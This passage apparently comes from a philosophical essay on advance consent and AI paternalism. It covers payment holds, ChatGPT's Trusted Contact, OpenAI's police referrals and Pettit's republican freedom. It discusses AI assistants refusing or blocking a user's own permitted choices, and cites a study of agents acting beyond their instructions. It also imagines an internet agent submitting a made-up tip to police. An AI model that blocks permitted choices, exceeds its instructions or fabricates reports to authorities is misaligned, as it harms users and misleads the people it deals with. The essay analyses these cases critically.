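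This is a simple form of advance consent. The customer chooses the amount, and the bank does not need to judge her state of mind or guess whether a payment is suspicious. She can always unlock the money, but doing so requires a trip and some time. The lock is most useful against a thief who has taken over her phone. It also gives a customer in the middle of a scam a chance to think, or to mention to a bank clerk why she needs the money.

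A lock is much weaker against a scammer the customer trusts. In more than four in five of the scams that Singapore's police recorded in 2024, the victims made the transfers themselves. A man who believes he is helping his fiancée or obeying a government official will go to the branch and unlock the account. Some victims keep paying after the police, the bank and their own children have all told them it is a fraud.

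Parliament passed the Protection from Scams Act for these cases in January 2025, and it came into force that July. If police have good reason to believe someone is about to send money to a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, for 30 days each. The person can ask for money to live on, and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The government describes the orders as a last resort when persuasion has failed.

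Nobody who receives such an order has consented to it. The best defence of these orders compares the victim with Mill's traveller at the damaged bridge, since the victim wants to help a fiancée who does not exist. The fraud also makes his agreement to the payments invalid, so the police are preventing a crime against him, even though they restrict his account and not the scammer's.

However, this man has already heard the warning and rejected it, so soft paternalism no longer seems to allow anyone to stop him. A soft paternalist could reply that a person can be told something without knowing it, and that a skilled scammer prepares victims to distrust the people who will warn them. This reply is good when the police can show that the fiancée's photographs belong to somebody else. It is dangerous as a general principle, because officials could then treat anyone who disagrees with them as uninformed.

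The police may also be wrong. A man may really have a girlfriend abroad whom his children dislike, and the order would keep him from supporting her for up to six months. The bank lock avoids this risk because the customer chooses it himself, so nobody has to judge his relationships. The possibility of police error makes the appeal important, but the final decision rests with the head of the police force. That is a weaker safeguard than Anna has, since a judge decides whether she can be admitted to a hospital ward.

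Advance consent could fill part of the gap between the two measures. A customer might tell her bank that if the police and her daughter both believe someone is deceiving her, it should hold any large transfer for three days, whatever she says at the time. She would choose who may question her judgement before a scammer could turn her against them. To protect her from the daughter as well, the clause should require the police to agree, and the hold should end after three days unless the police obtain an order. The clause would not help people who never sign one, and the low take-up of Dutch directives and gambling bans suggests that most people would not sign.

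## When do AI systems step in today, and on what authority?

Mara's assistant can hold a payment only because she gave it access to her money. Most people who talk to a chatbot have given it no such power. But the company that runs the chatbot can scan their messages, refuse their requests, close their accounts or contact someone else. These measures affect people very differently, so they need different kinds of authority.

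### Six ways to step in

| Step | What it would mean for Mara | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The assistant reminds her of her rule or tells her the odds | Nothing, unless the advice misleads or badgers her |
| Decline to help | It won't send the $1,000, but she can still pay through her bank's website | A little convenience |
| Delay | It holds the payment until 6 a.m. | Tonight's bet |
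| Block | It refuses the payment and stops her from making it any other way | The choice itself |
| Alert a contact she chose | It tells her sister that something may be wrong | Some privacy |
| Report to the authorities | It sends her name and messages to the police | Privacy, and possibly her liberty |

The order is rough. An alert leaves Mara free to bet, so in one respect it restricts her less than a delay does. It comes further down because a delay ends at 6 a.m., while the company can't undo an alert or control what Mara's sister does after reading it.

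Kühler (2021) argues in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* that users don't agree to all of this just by signing up. He imagines a health app that suggests meals and leaves out foods it has classed as bad for the user. She installed the app on purpose, but she can't have consented to omissions she doesn't know about. Likewise, someone who lets a friend influence his everyday decisions can still object if the friend hides good options from him. General consent that doesn't cover such omissions is even less likely to cover a message to the user's mother.

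Kühler also thinks such an app can itself be the paternalist. It has no intentions, but it behaves as if it had a notion of the user's good and chooses its own means of promoting it. He compares the people behind the app to parents who tell an older child to watch a younger one, since the older child then does the interfering. Unlike the older child, though, an app cannot answer for what it did, so Mara's complaint still has to go to the company.

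### Does declining to help override anyone?

AI systems today usually don't override a person's choices. OpenAI, for example, trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and to offer crisis lines instead. Quong might still call the refusal paternalistic, but it takes away nothing that belonged to the user and leaves them as free as before. OpenAI also has a strong reason not to take part in a death.

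Declining a request becomes an override when the AI is the person's only way to get something that is already theirs. Suppose a blind man operates his phone entirely through a voice assistant, and it won't read him his own biopsy result because the news might upset him. The assistant has only declined a request, but the effect on him is the same as if someone had hidden the letter from him. The same would be true of Mara's money if her bank dealt with customers only through the assistant. The problem can also arise with devices, such as the car Kühler imagines that will not start when it detects that its driver is too drunk or tired to drive safely. In that case, the danger to other road users justifies the override.

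The company has a good case for refusing to take part in a choice it thinks harmful when the person can go elsewhere. But someone who holds the only key to another person's property can't treat opening the door as a favour. Likewise, if the assistant is the person's only route, the company needs reasons that would justify blocking her.

We can tell which case we are in by asking what the person could do next without the AI, and how long it would take. Mara could log in to her bank in two minutes, so a refusal barely restricts her. If people come to do most of their banking and form-filling through AI agents, the same refusal will restrict them much more, even if the rule behind it stays the same. It also matters whether the assistant tells the user that it has refused, because a user who doesn't know that it has dropped her request has no reason to look for another way to do it.

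### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. In judging whether a request is too harmful, Claude should consider, among other things, whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. This closely resembles the distinction between self-regarding and other-regarding acts. The overall position resembles the weighted version of sovereignty, since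 Claude should also care about a user's long-term flourishing.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was more libertarian than the current version, aiming to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. The current version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This differs slightly from leaving them alone. For example, a model might strengthen Mara's ability to choose by asking her at 1 a.m. what she would say at noon, even though she would rather not be asked.

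OpenAI and Anthropic also protect users' choices in different ways. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Its models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says it chose this approach because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Anthropic relies more on Claude's own judgement about how to balance welfare and autonomy. A chain of command is more predictable, but it offers less guidance when a user's instructions on different days conflict.

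Both companies limit this deference when a user's life may be at risk. Anthropic wants Claude to point the user to emergency services or basic safety information, whatever instructions the business deploying it has given. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that call for earlier intervention and encourage involving parents or other trusted adults. All these measures are advice or refusal, the two mildest steps in the table.

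When a user may endanger somebody else, Claude may decline to help. But Anthropic wants strict limits on Claude stepping in uninvited to prevent harm. For now, it wants Claude to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it doubts that Claude's judgement is good enough and mistakes could be serious. OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly told the model to offer safety advice and resources in an emergency but not to contact anyone itself. OpenAI does refer some users to the police, but staff make those decisions after separate monitoring software flags a conversation, so the company has to defend its own authority to intervene, not the model's.

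Neither document guarantees what a model will do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. Mara's conflict with her own rule is one such case.

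Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes a firmer rule. The paper mainly proposes training AI systems in a worldview on which our universe is a simulation that exists for the sake of free human lives, but readers can assess the rule without accepting that worldview. When a competent, informed person refuses help, even if it would save her life, the AI may offer assistance and information but never impose them. If nobody can know what she would choose, for example because she is unconscious, the AI helps, since she can refuse help later but cannot reverse her death. The AI does not coerce or deceive one person on behalf of another. It may, however, protect a person from someone who is trying to coerce or harm them, because it does not owe respect to choices of that kind.

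This is close to soft paternalism combined with Mill's harm principle. Habdank also rules out interventions based on speculation about distant harm, so an AI could not stop Mara from gambling on the grounds that it might one day damage her family. But the rule depends heavily on what "competent" means, and a chatbot can judge competence only from a person's words. The rule also seems to leave no room for self-binding. Mara is competent at 1 a.m. and is refusing the hold, so an AI that never overrode a competent refusal would release the money even if she had told it in advance not to.

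### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

The clearest example of advance consent in a widely used chatbot is Trusted Contact, an optional feature that OpenAI began to introduce on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the company's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

1. **Nomination.** An adult user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative.
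2. **Acceptance.** OpenAI sends that person an invitation explaining the role. The feature starts only if they accept within a week.
3. **Detection.** Automated software looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. **Warning.** If the software flags a conversation for review, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
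5. **Human review.** Trained reviewers assess the situation. OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
6. **Notice.** If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and encouraging them to check in. It includes no transcripts or details of the chat.
7. **Removal.** The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw.

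This consent clause has all five parts, although some are vague. The trigger is a "serious safety concern", which has shifted slightly from self-harm in the May announcement to suicide on the help page. The permitted action is one short message, and the clause lasts until somebody ends it. OpenAI's software and reviewers decide whether the trigger has occurred, and the user decides whether to withdraw.

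Telling a friend about a user's suicidal thoughts would normally betray a confidence, but here the user has permitted OpenAI to tell them. As long as that permission stands, the notice is not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition. The contact's acceptance also matters, because being nominated shouldn't by itself make anyone responsible for answering such a message.

Anna cannot revoke her Dutch directive during an episode, but a ChatGPT user can remove her Trusted Contact in the middle of a crisis. The warning even gives her a reason to do so. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR, in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. A user who feels this way might remove her contact to spare him when she most needs him.

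Still, easy removal seems right for this feature. People are probably more willing to sign up for something they can leave, and OpenAI does not assess anyone's capacity, so it would have no good basis for ignoring a removal. Easy removal also avoids most of the puzzle about whether a person's earlier choice can bind her later self, because a user who leaves her contact in place after the warning could have withdrawn her permission just before the notice went out.

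People can give permission in advance only if they know they have the option. In September 2026, NPR reported that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a message about Trusted Contact. When a colleague set up a new account, ChatGPT let her choose a voice but did not mention the feature. When she asked about it by name, the chatbot first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI replied that the feature was not yet available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users who type about suicidal thoughts. The company said adoption was good but gave no numbers.

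A handful of journalists is a small sample, but the one who set up a new account did so without hearing of the feature. Suggesting it only once someone is in distress undermines its purpose. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR it would be ideal to offer it to everyone before any emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Nobody has yet shown that the feature saves lives, and Lockman wants to see research before she believes it does.

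### Parents and the police

OpenAI also sends two kinds of alert that don't depend on the user's permission. One goes to parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that these parents can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notice gives only the information they need to support the teenager's safety.

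The authority for these alerts comes from the parents' responsibility for their child. Few people would give a 14-year-old's refusal the same weight as an adult's. The arrangement is most troubling when a parent is the cause of the distress, because the teenager can't choose a friend as the trusted contact instead, as an adult with a controlling family can.

In 2025, OpenAI announced that it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI directed suicidal users to professional help instead of contacting the police. This difference follows the harm principle, since users who endanger only themselves keep a say in who finds out, but can't veto a warning if they threaten someone else.

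Critics asked how the company would avoid false reports. Futurism suggested that someone could impersonate an enemy and type violent threats so that armed police would raid the enemy's home. A reviewer who reads only the conversation might not be able to detect the impersonation.

The best-known case began in June 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI closed it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home and six people at a local school, and then took her own life.

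In a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. She described these changes, some of which OpenAI had made before the shooting:

- A case can now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time.
- Experts in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases.
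- OpenAI will set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police.
- It will improve its detection of banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. Global News reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it had asked exactly when the company adopted them and received no answer. The company's public wording has also become firmer. In 2025 it said it "may" refer imminent threats, and in April 2026 it said it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk.

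Imminence was a poor test for OpenAI to use. A distant danger normally leaves time for gentler measures, but only if someone can keep watching. When OpenAI closed the account, it lost track of the user it was worried about, and it did not find her second account until police had named her. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so nobody could truthfully have called it imminent in June. A company about to cut off a user it considers dangerous should ask whether anyone else will be able to notice if the danger grows.

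British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leaders declined. If that is true, OpenAI had the evidence but set its threshold for reporting too high. The complaint also challenges OpenAI's appeal to the user's privacy. OpenAI's terms allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to.

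Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the lawsuit's claim that one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but the police in the *Tarasoff* case received a warning about Poddar and let him go. In their own lawsuits, victims' families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. That would be a bad reason to ignore strong evidence about one person, but any company that scans hundreds of millions of people's conversations has to decide what to do about thousands of cases.

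### How often would an alarm be right?

An example with invented figures shows why scale matters. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, of whom 1 million are at serious risk of suicide. Detection software flags 90% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, but many of them may be in no danger.

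| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alarm | 900,000 | 7,990,000 | 8,890,000 |
| No alarm | 100,000 | 791,010,000 | 791,110,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 799,000,000 | 800,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in ten is right, even though the software sounds very accurate. People who are not at risk so outnumber those who are that if the software wrongly flags just 1% of them, that is still almost 8 million people.

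Should anyone act on such an alarm? Let *M* be the harm of missing someone at risk and *F* the harm of acting on a false alarm. If acting always prevents *M*, and we count only expected harm, it is worth acting when

0.9 million × *M* > 7.99 million × *F*.

This is true when *M* is more than about nine times *F*. If acting helps only one at-risk person in ten, *M* has to be about 89 times *F*.

A message to a trusted contact can meet even the higher figure. A false alarm may lead to an embarrassing phone call, which is a much smaller harm than the death that may follow a missed case. People who sign up have also accepted some risk of mistakes, and OpenAI's sample notice warns the contact that the company's systems may misread a conversation.

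Locking people out of their phones or bank accounts is different because nearly 8 million people would lose access to things they might need that night, such as the fare home or a pharmacy's number. The lock could also hurt the people it was meant to protect, since someone in danger may need her phone to call a friend. So *F* is much larger, and the benefit is less certain. The calculation also counts only harm, but anyone who believes in sovereignty will object to overriding 8 million competent adults even if each loses very little.

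Human review can raise the share of notices that are right. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 10% of the true ones, 810,000 true alarms and 799,000 false ones would remain, so about half the notices would be right. But 8.89 million reviews at five minutes each would take about 740,000 hours. A small team could handle the reviews only if few people had signed up or the software flagged far fewer conversations, and software set to flag fewer would miss more people who need help.

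The odds are far worse for violence, which is rarer. If 1,000 of the 800 million users were planning an attack and the software were just as accurate, it would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag about 8 million other people. Only one alarm in roughly 8,900 would be right. No police force could use a list like that, so an automated alarm can justify a closer look but not a report to the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people had already taken that closer look by reading the conversations.

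AI agents that can use the internet might also contact the authorities when nobody intended it. For example, an agent researching an old murder case might find a police website that collects tips from the public and submit one it made up. Detectives might waste days on it, or question an innocent person, before anyone at the company noticed. If a person had to approve every message from an agent to the authorities, that person could stop the tip before it reached the police.

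### What users accept and what they choose

People seem to draw a similar line between help and control. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied how 305 people reacted to AI assistants that took varying degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism, which here seems to mean mild, supportive interventions rather than the view about voluntary choice. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even when they did not think the action reduced their autonomy.

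The last result makes more sense if people want not just many options but also to decide for themselves, as Enoch did when his daughter withheld the salt. But the study measured people's reactions to an assistant, and they might react differently after it had saved them from a serious mistake.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules that users write themselves protect them when an AI agent goes beyond their instructions. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. For another group, an AI model reviewed each action automatically. The rest wrote a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending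 money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and opening private information.

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. The share of unwanted actions blocked in their group was 20 percentage points lower than with case-by-case approval and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in their group.

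The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show exactly why the rules did worse. Choosing "ask" can't fully explain this, because the people who approved or rejected every action also decided at the last moment, and they blocked more. The experiment also tested whether people can restrain an agent, whereas Mara wants an agent to restrain her. But it does show that people can write a rule without settling the question in advance. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it.

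Mara's rule has the same weakness. If "hold" means the assistant waits for her to confirm the payment, she has in effect chosen "ask", and at 1 a.m. she will confirm it. The sentence telling the assistant to ignore her night-time orders makes the rule "never" until morning. In the experiment, at most 26 of the 140 rules were "never", because the rest were "ask".

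## What safeguards separate protection from control?

Suppose Mara adds the missing sentence, so that her assistant has to ignore her night-time orders until morning. The company behind the assistant can now refuse her and enforce the refusal. She gave the company this power to protect her savings, but it could also use the power for its own purposes, or for her good in ways she never agreed to.

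### Power that someone can use at will

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if nobody ever does. He calls this domination. Under his original definition, which *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes, one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the second is in a position to make. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary".

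Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit points out that even if every door is open, a doorkeeper may be able to shut any of them at will. Anyone who walks through then does so only because the doorkeeper allows it.

The standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases, but only for as long as the master stays kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry describes another slave, who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would become freer by getting better at pleasing his master, which is hard to believe.

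A well-meant power to block payments can have the same effect. Suppose the company's terms let it hold any payment it thinks a customer will regret, and in a year it holds none of Mara's. She knows it could, so she starts placing her orders at lunchtime, labels a transfer "birthday present" to be safe, and avoids telling the assistant that she has had a bad week. She has begun to defer to the company, so she does not pass Pettit's "eyeball test", which requires that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

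Pettit objects to only some powers to block a person's choices. In his example, which the entry repeats, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep her from a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he answers to her for how he uses the keys. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) adds that Bob would dominate her if he made her wait because she annoyed him, or because he had decided that waiting was good for her.

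Protection differs from control in what happens when the person withdraws consent in the agreed way. Tonight, Bob keeps the cupboard shut whether he is protecting Andrea or controlling her. Once she gives notice and the 24 hours run out, a protective Bob hands over the keys instead of considering whether she ought to have them. Likewise, if Mara cancels her clause in the way it allows and the holds continue, the company was not acting on her terms.

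Some republicans think that power is answerable as long as effective rules control it and everyone concerned knows them. Knowing the rules would help Mara predict what the company will do. But the entry describes an imaginary community that regulates life in tiny detail by rules everyone knows, and most people would not want to live there. A company could likewise publish forty pages of precise conditions for holding payments. Mara needs to know the rules and also have a say in what they are.

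### Does this add anything to ordinary liberty?

William Paley objected in 1785 that domination is only another name for insecurity. On this view, the trouble with a kindly master is that he may not stay kind. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed this objection and, according to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, hold that our present freedom depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with us later. Carter concludes that the ordinary liberal definition of freedom yields the same judgements about unfreedom that republicans use to reject it. Mara could then complain about the company's terms without mentioning domination, on the ground that the company will probably hold one of her payments some day.

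Pettit replies that it matters how we make interference unlikely. We can try to improve the master's character, or we can reduce his power over others. As Goldwater explains, Pettit thinks that being unfree means being subject to someone's power, however likely interference may be.

Suppose two companies are each very unlikely to hold a payment wrongly. One has a scrupulous founder and no rules. The other has rules that Mara helped write and an outside body that enforces them. Carter and Kramer would say that she is equally free with either if the probabilities really are equal. But the founder may sell the company next month, and a proper estimate would have to include that risk. In practice, both sides should prefer the company with rules, because an outsider can check rules much more easily than character. Pettit's advice is therefore useful even to someone who rejects his definition of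 freedom.

*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) challenges Pettit on whether domination limits a person's freedom when she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. Mara, for example, might like the company's discretion and feel looked after. Pettit's 2024 chapter suggests an answer by distinguishing a hindrance that someone welcomes from one that is subject to her will. A prisoner who comes to enjoy prison is still not free. Mara's power to end the discretion therefore helps protect her freedom in a way that her liking for it doesn't.

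Simpson goes further and argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere alone. All three are kind, but any two could join forces against the slave, so he lives as he likes only because they let him. Simpson argues that everyone who lives among other people is in this position. The company, its auditor and its regulator could join forces against Mara in the same way. No list of safeguards can rule that out, but Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how much difficulty or danger the interferer would face. Each safeguard makes misuse harder, even if the arrangement still relies on some people being honest.

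### How consent changes the case for intervening

Pope argues that hard paternalism is justified if and only if seven conditions hold. He is considering people who have not consented, so some of his conditions serve no purpose when a person has consented.

| Pope's condition | What remains of it while Mara's clause is in force |
|---|---|
| There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold | The evidence has to show that she agreed and that the trigger has occurred |
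| The aim is to protect the person from significant harm | Nothing; she may guard against small losses if she wants to |
| Her autonomy interest in the conduct is low, or is high but irrational | Nothing, unless her values have changed |
| No morally preferable, less restrictive alternative is available | Little; she may choose a lock even if a reminder would do |
| The restriction is very likely to work | She should know how likely it is before she agrees |
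| The harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes | It still applies to harms that she did not foresee |
| It is no more restrictive than necessary | It still applies wherever her clause is unclear |

Pope's model case is the seat belt law. Buckling up is a minor inconvenience, few people care much about driving unbelted, and a belt can prevent death or crippling injury. Mara's bet is different because she wants to place it and can afford to lose. The company could not show that the harm was significant, but her consent means it doesn't have to, because she has already decided to protect $1,000.

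With her consent, the company therefore does not have to prove what would be hardest to prove. If that consent is invalid, or if the company goes beyond it, all seven conditions apply in full, and the hold on her $1,000 does not meet them.

### The safeguards, and what goes wrong without them

Agreement must be informed and free from pressure, or the clause may reflect a mistake or someone else's wishes. Mara should know what the clause will cover, how often such clauses fail and how she can end it. This information could have helped most of the savers in Anett John's experiment, who defaulted and incurred penalties they had chosen. Mara should also agree to the clause during the day and not straight after a heavy loss.

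The company should leave the clause off until Mara turns it on, rather than avoid asking by switching it on for everyone and letting people opt out. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, notes that some employees stay in a default retirement plan because they never look at the paperwork. Sunstein defends such defaults on the grounds that every choice has to be framed somehow. Koralus answers that this does not make deliberate steering inevitable, just as the existence of cities does not show that they were all planned. He fears that AI could turn mild steering into control of a whole population's choices. Researchers dispute how strongly defaults and framing affect behaviour, and Koralus cites an analysis that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias. But a default that Mara never noticed would bind her even if it had not influenced her.

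The service must also remain available to people who decline. Suppose Mara's bank deals with customers only through the assistant, and customers must accept the clause to use it. Her agreement would then show only that she needs an account to pay her rent. The entry on republicanism mentions two ways to reduce domination: curbing the power itself and making people less dependent on whoever holds it. A customer who can refuse the clause and keep her account is less dependent.

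A small permission can grow if it has no specific trigger. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that if the people of England could compel the American colonists to pay one penny, "they may compel them to pay the last penny they have". A company with permission to stop "harmful" payments can use it to stop a bet, a donation or a plane ticket. A specific trigger also limits what the company has to find out. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system should infer only what its response requires. To apply Mara's clause, the assistant needs only the payee, the amount and the time, so it doesn't have to decide whether she is an addict.

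Even when the company is right to intervene, it might do too much. If it froze Mara's account to stop one bet, it could leave her stranded for the night. Xu and colleagues use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for danger that a protective measure creates or worsens. They recommend responses that are proportionate to the danger and, where possible, reversible. Holding one payment until noon meets both requirements, unlike telling her employer about it, which would be excessive and couldn't be undone.

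The assistant should tell Mara about a hold when it places it, because she cannot challenge a hold she does not know about. If it reported only that "the payment could not be completed", she might blame the betting site or try again with another card. It should tell her that it has held the payment, which clause it acted under, and when the hold will end.

Whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred should have no stake in the answer. A company would have a reason to classify too many payments as gambling if it earned interest on held money, or too few if it took a fee on each completed payment. A trigger based on the time and a fixed amount leaves little to decide except what counts as a betting site, and for that the clause could refer to a public regulator's list instead of the company's own.

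An expiry date keeps consent from outlasting the reasons for it. Mara's clause ends after 90 days and should be renewed only if she explicitly agrees again. The company's conclusions about her should expire too. Xu and colleagues warn that a system that stores its assessment of someone turns a passing situation into a label. If the assistant still treated Mara as a problem gambler a year later and gave her cautious answers about mortgages, the clause would in effect still be restricting her after it had expired.

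An appeal lets a person correct the assistant's mistakes. Suppose the assistant holds up Mara's $400 deposit for a holiday flat because the owner's company also runs a casino. Mara doesn't want to cancel her gambling clause, only to have someone confirm that it doesn't apply. A human reviewer should be able to do that within minutes, and should ask only whether the payment was a bet. If the reviewer also considered how badly she wanted to place a bet, Mara could easily use appeals to get around the clause.

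Finally, one mistaken hold looks like bad luck, but a log might show a pattern, such as 15 of the company's last 40 holds having nothing to do with gambling. Mara should be able to read her own log, and somebody outside the company should be able to inspect all the holds. Pettit raises the problem of who guards the guardians when discussing the state, and it applies to anyone who reviews their own conduct. Because the log also lists the nights Mara tried to gamble, the company should delete it once the deadline for complaints has passed.

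### A way out that neither empties the clause nor traps her

A clause that Mara can end with one tap at 1 a.m. is only a reminder, but one she cannot end at all will bind her even if a friend's death changes what she cares about, or she realizes she agreed to it mainly to please her brother. Changing the clause's length doesn't solve this, because even a one-week lock with no exit would leave her stuck for that week.

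A delay is the usual way to tell a temptation from a considered change of mind. But Andrea's 24-hour delay would not suit Mara. If she gave notice at 1 a.m. on Wednesday, the delay would end at 1 a.m. on Thursday, when she is likely to be tempted again. The time of day when she can end the clause matters more for her than the length of the wait. She could be allowed to end it with immediate effect between noon and 6 p.m. on any day, so she would never have to wait more than 18 hours.

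This exit will sometimes fail to protect her, because she may still want to bet at noon, cancel the clause and lose the money that evening. But if the company could refuse a cancellation whenever it thought her reason was poor, it would be back in the position of the second Bob. It should therefore accept a noon cancellation without asking for a reason or repeatedly asking whether she is sure. It should also keep the cancellation private, in case somebody else wanted her to sign.

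The right delay depends on what the person is guarding against. A noon exit would be useless to Anna, whose manic episodes can last for weeks. But the longer a clause can delay a person's exit, the more it needs an outside check, such as the judge in Anna's case.

### Consent in the terms of service

A company might try to get all its authority from one sentence in its terms of service, such as "You authorise us to delay or decline any transaction that may harm you." Like most people, Mara tapped "I agree" without reading the terms when she installed the assistant, so her tap is poor evidence that she accepted this power. European law also limits how the company can use such a sentence.

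The first safeguard is data protection, since the company has to examine her payments to judge them. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) summarises what the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires of consent. A person must give it by a clear affirmative act, and it must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company with several purposes for using data needs consent for each. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. One tap to accept a long document that covers everything from sending payments to looking for signs of addiction falls well short of these requirements.

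The protective clause could probably still work if Mara withdrew her consent at 1 a.m. to the assistant's reading her payments, which it needs to do to recognise a bet. The GDPR governs the use of personal data, not the holding of money, and as Pistilli and Trevelin note, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. The company could probably rely on its contract with Mara to read the payee, amount and time, because it needs them to make any payment. It would have more trouble finding another ground for inferring that she has a gambling disorder, because European law gives health information extra protection. A simple trigger that uses only the payment details is therefore safer legally as well as morally.

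The idea behind the withdrawal rule is useful even where the rule doesn't apply. Dutch patients revoke a directive under the same conditions that applied when they made it. If Mara can set up her clause only between noon and 6 p.m., ending it during those hours is just as easy.

Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a contract term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that bind consumers irrevocably to conditions they had no real opportunity to read, let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, or give the business the exclusive right to interpret it. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract normally stands. A term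 that lets a company stop any transaction it considers harmful, using a definition of harm it can rewrite, would be hard to defend under this test.

The law helps less with a clause that Mara wrote herself, because the directive's fairness test doesn't cover individually negotiated terms. Under the directive, unclear wording is read in the consumer's favour, but that rule also gives no obvious answer here. Mara is the consumer both at 1 a.m., when the better reading for her is to release the money, and at noon, when it may be to hold it.

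### When an AI shapes the consent

Mara may have written her rule after talking to the assistant about it. Suppose the company earns more when customers hand over more decisions. The morning after a bad loss, the assistant might suggest a broad clause in a kind voice and offer to set it up for her, all without saying anything false.

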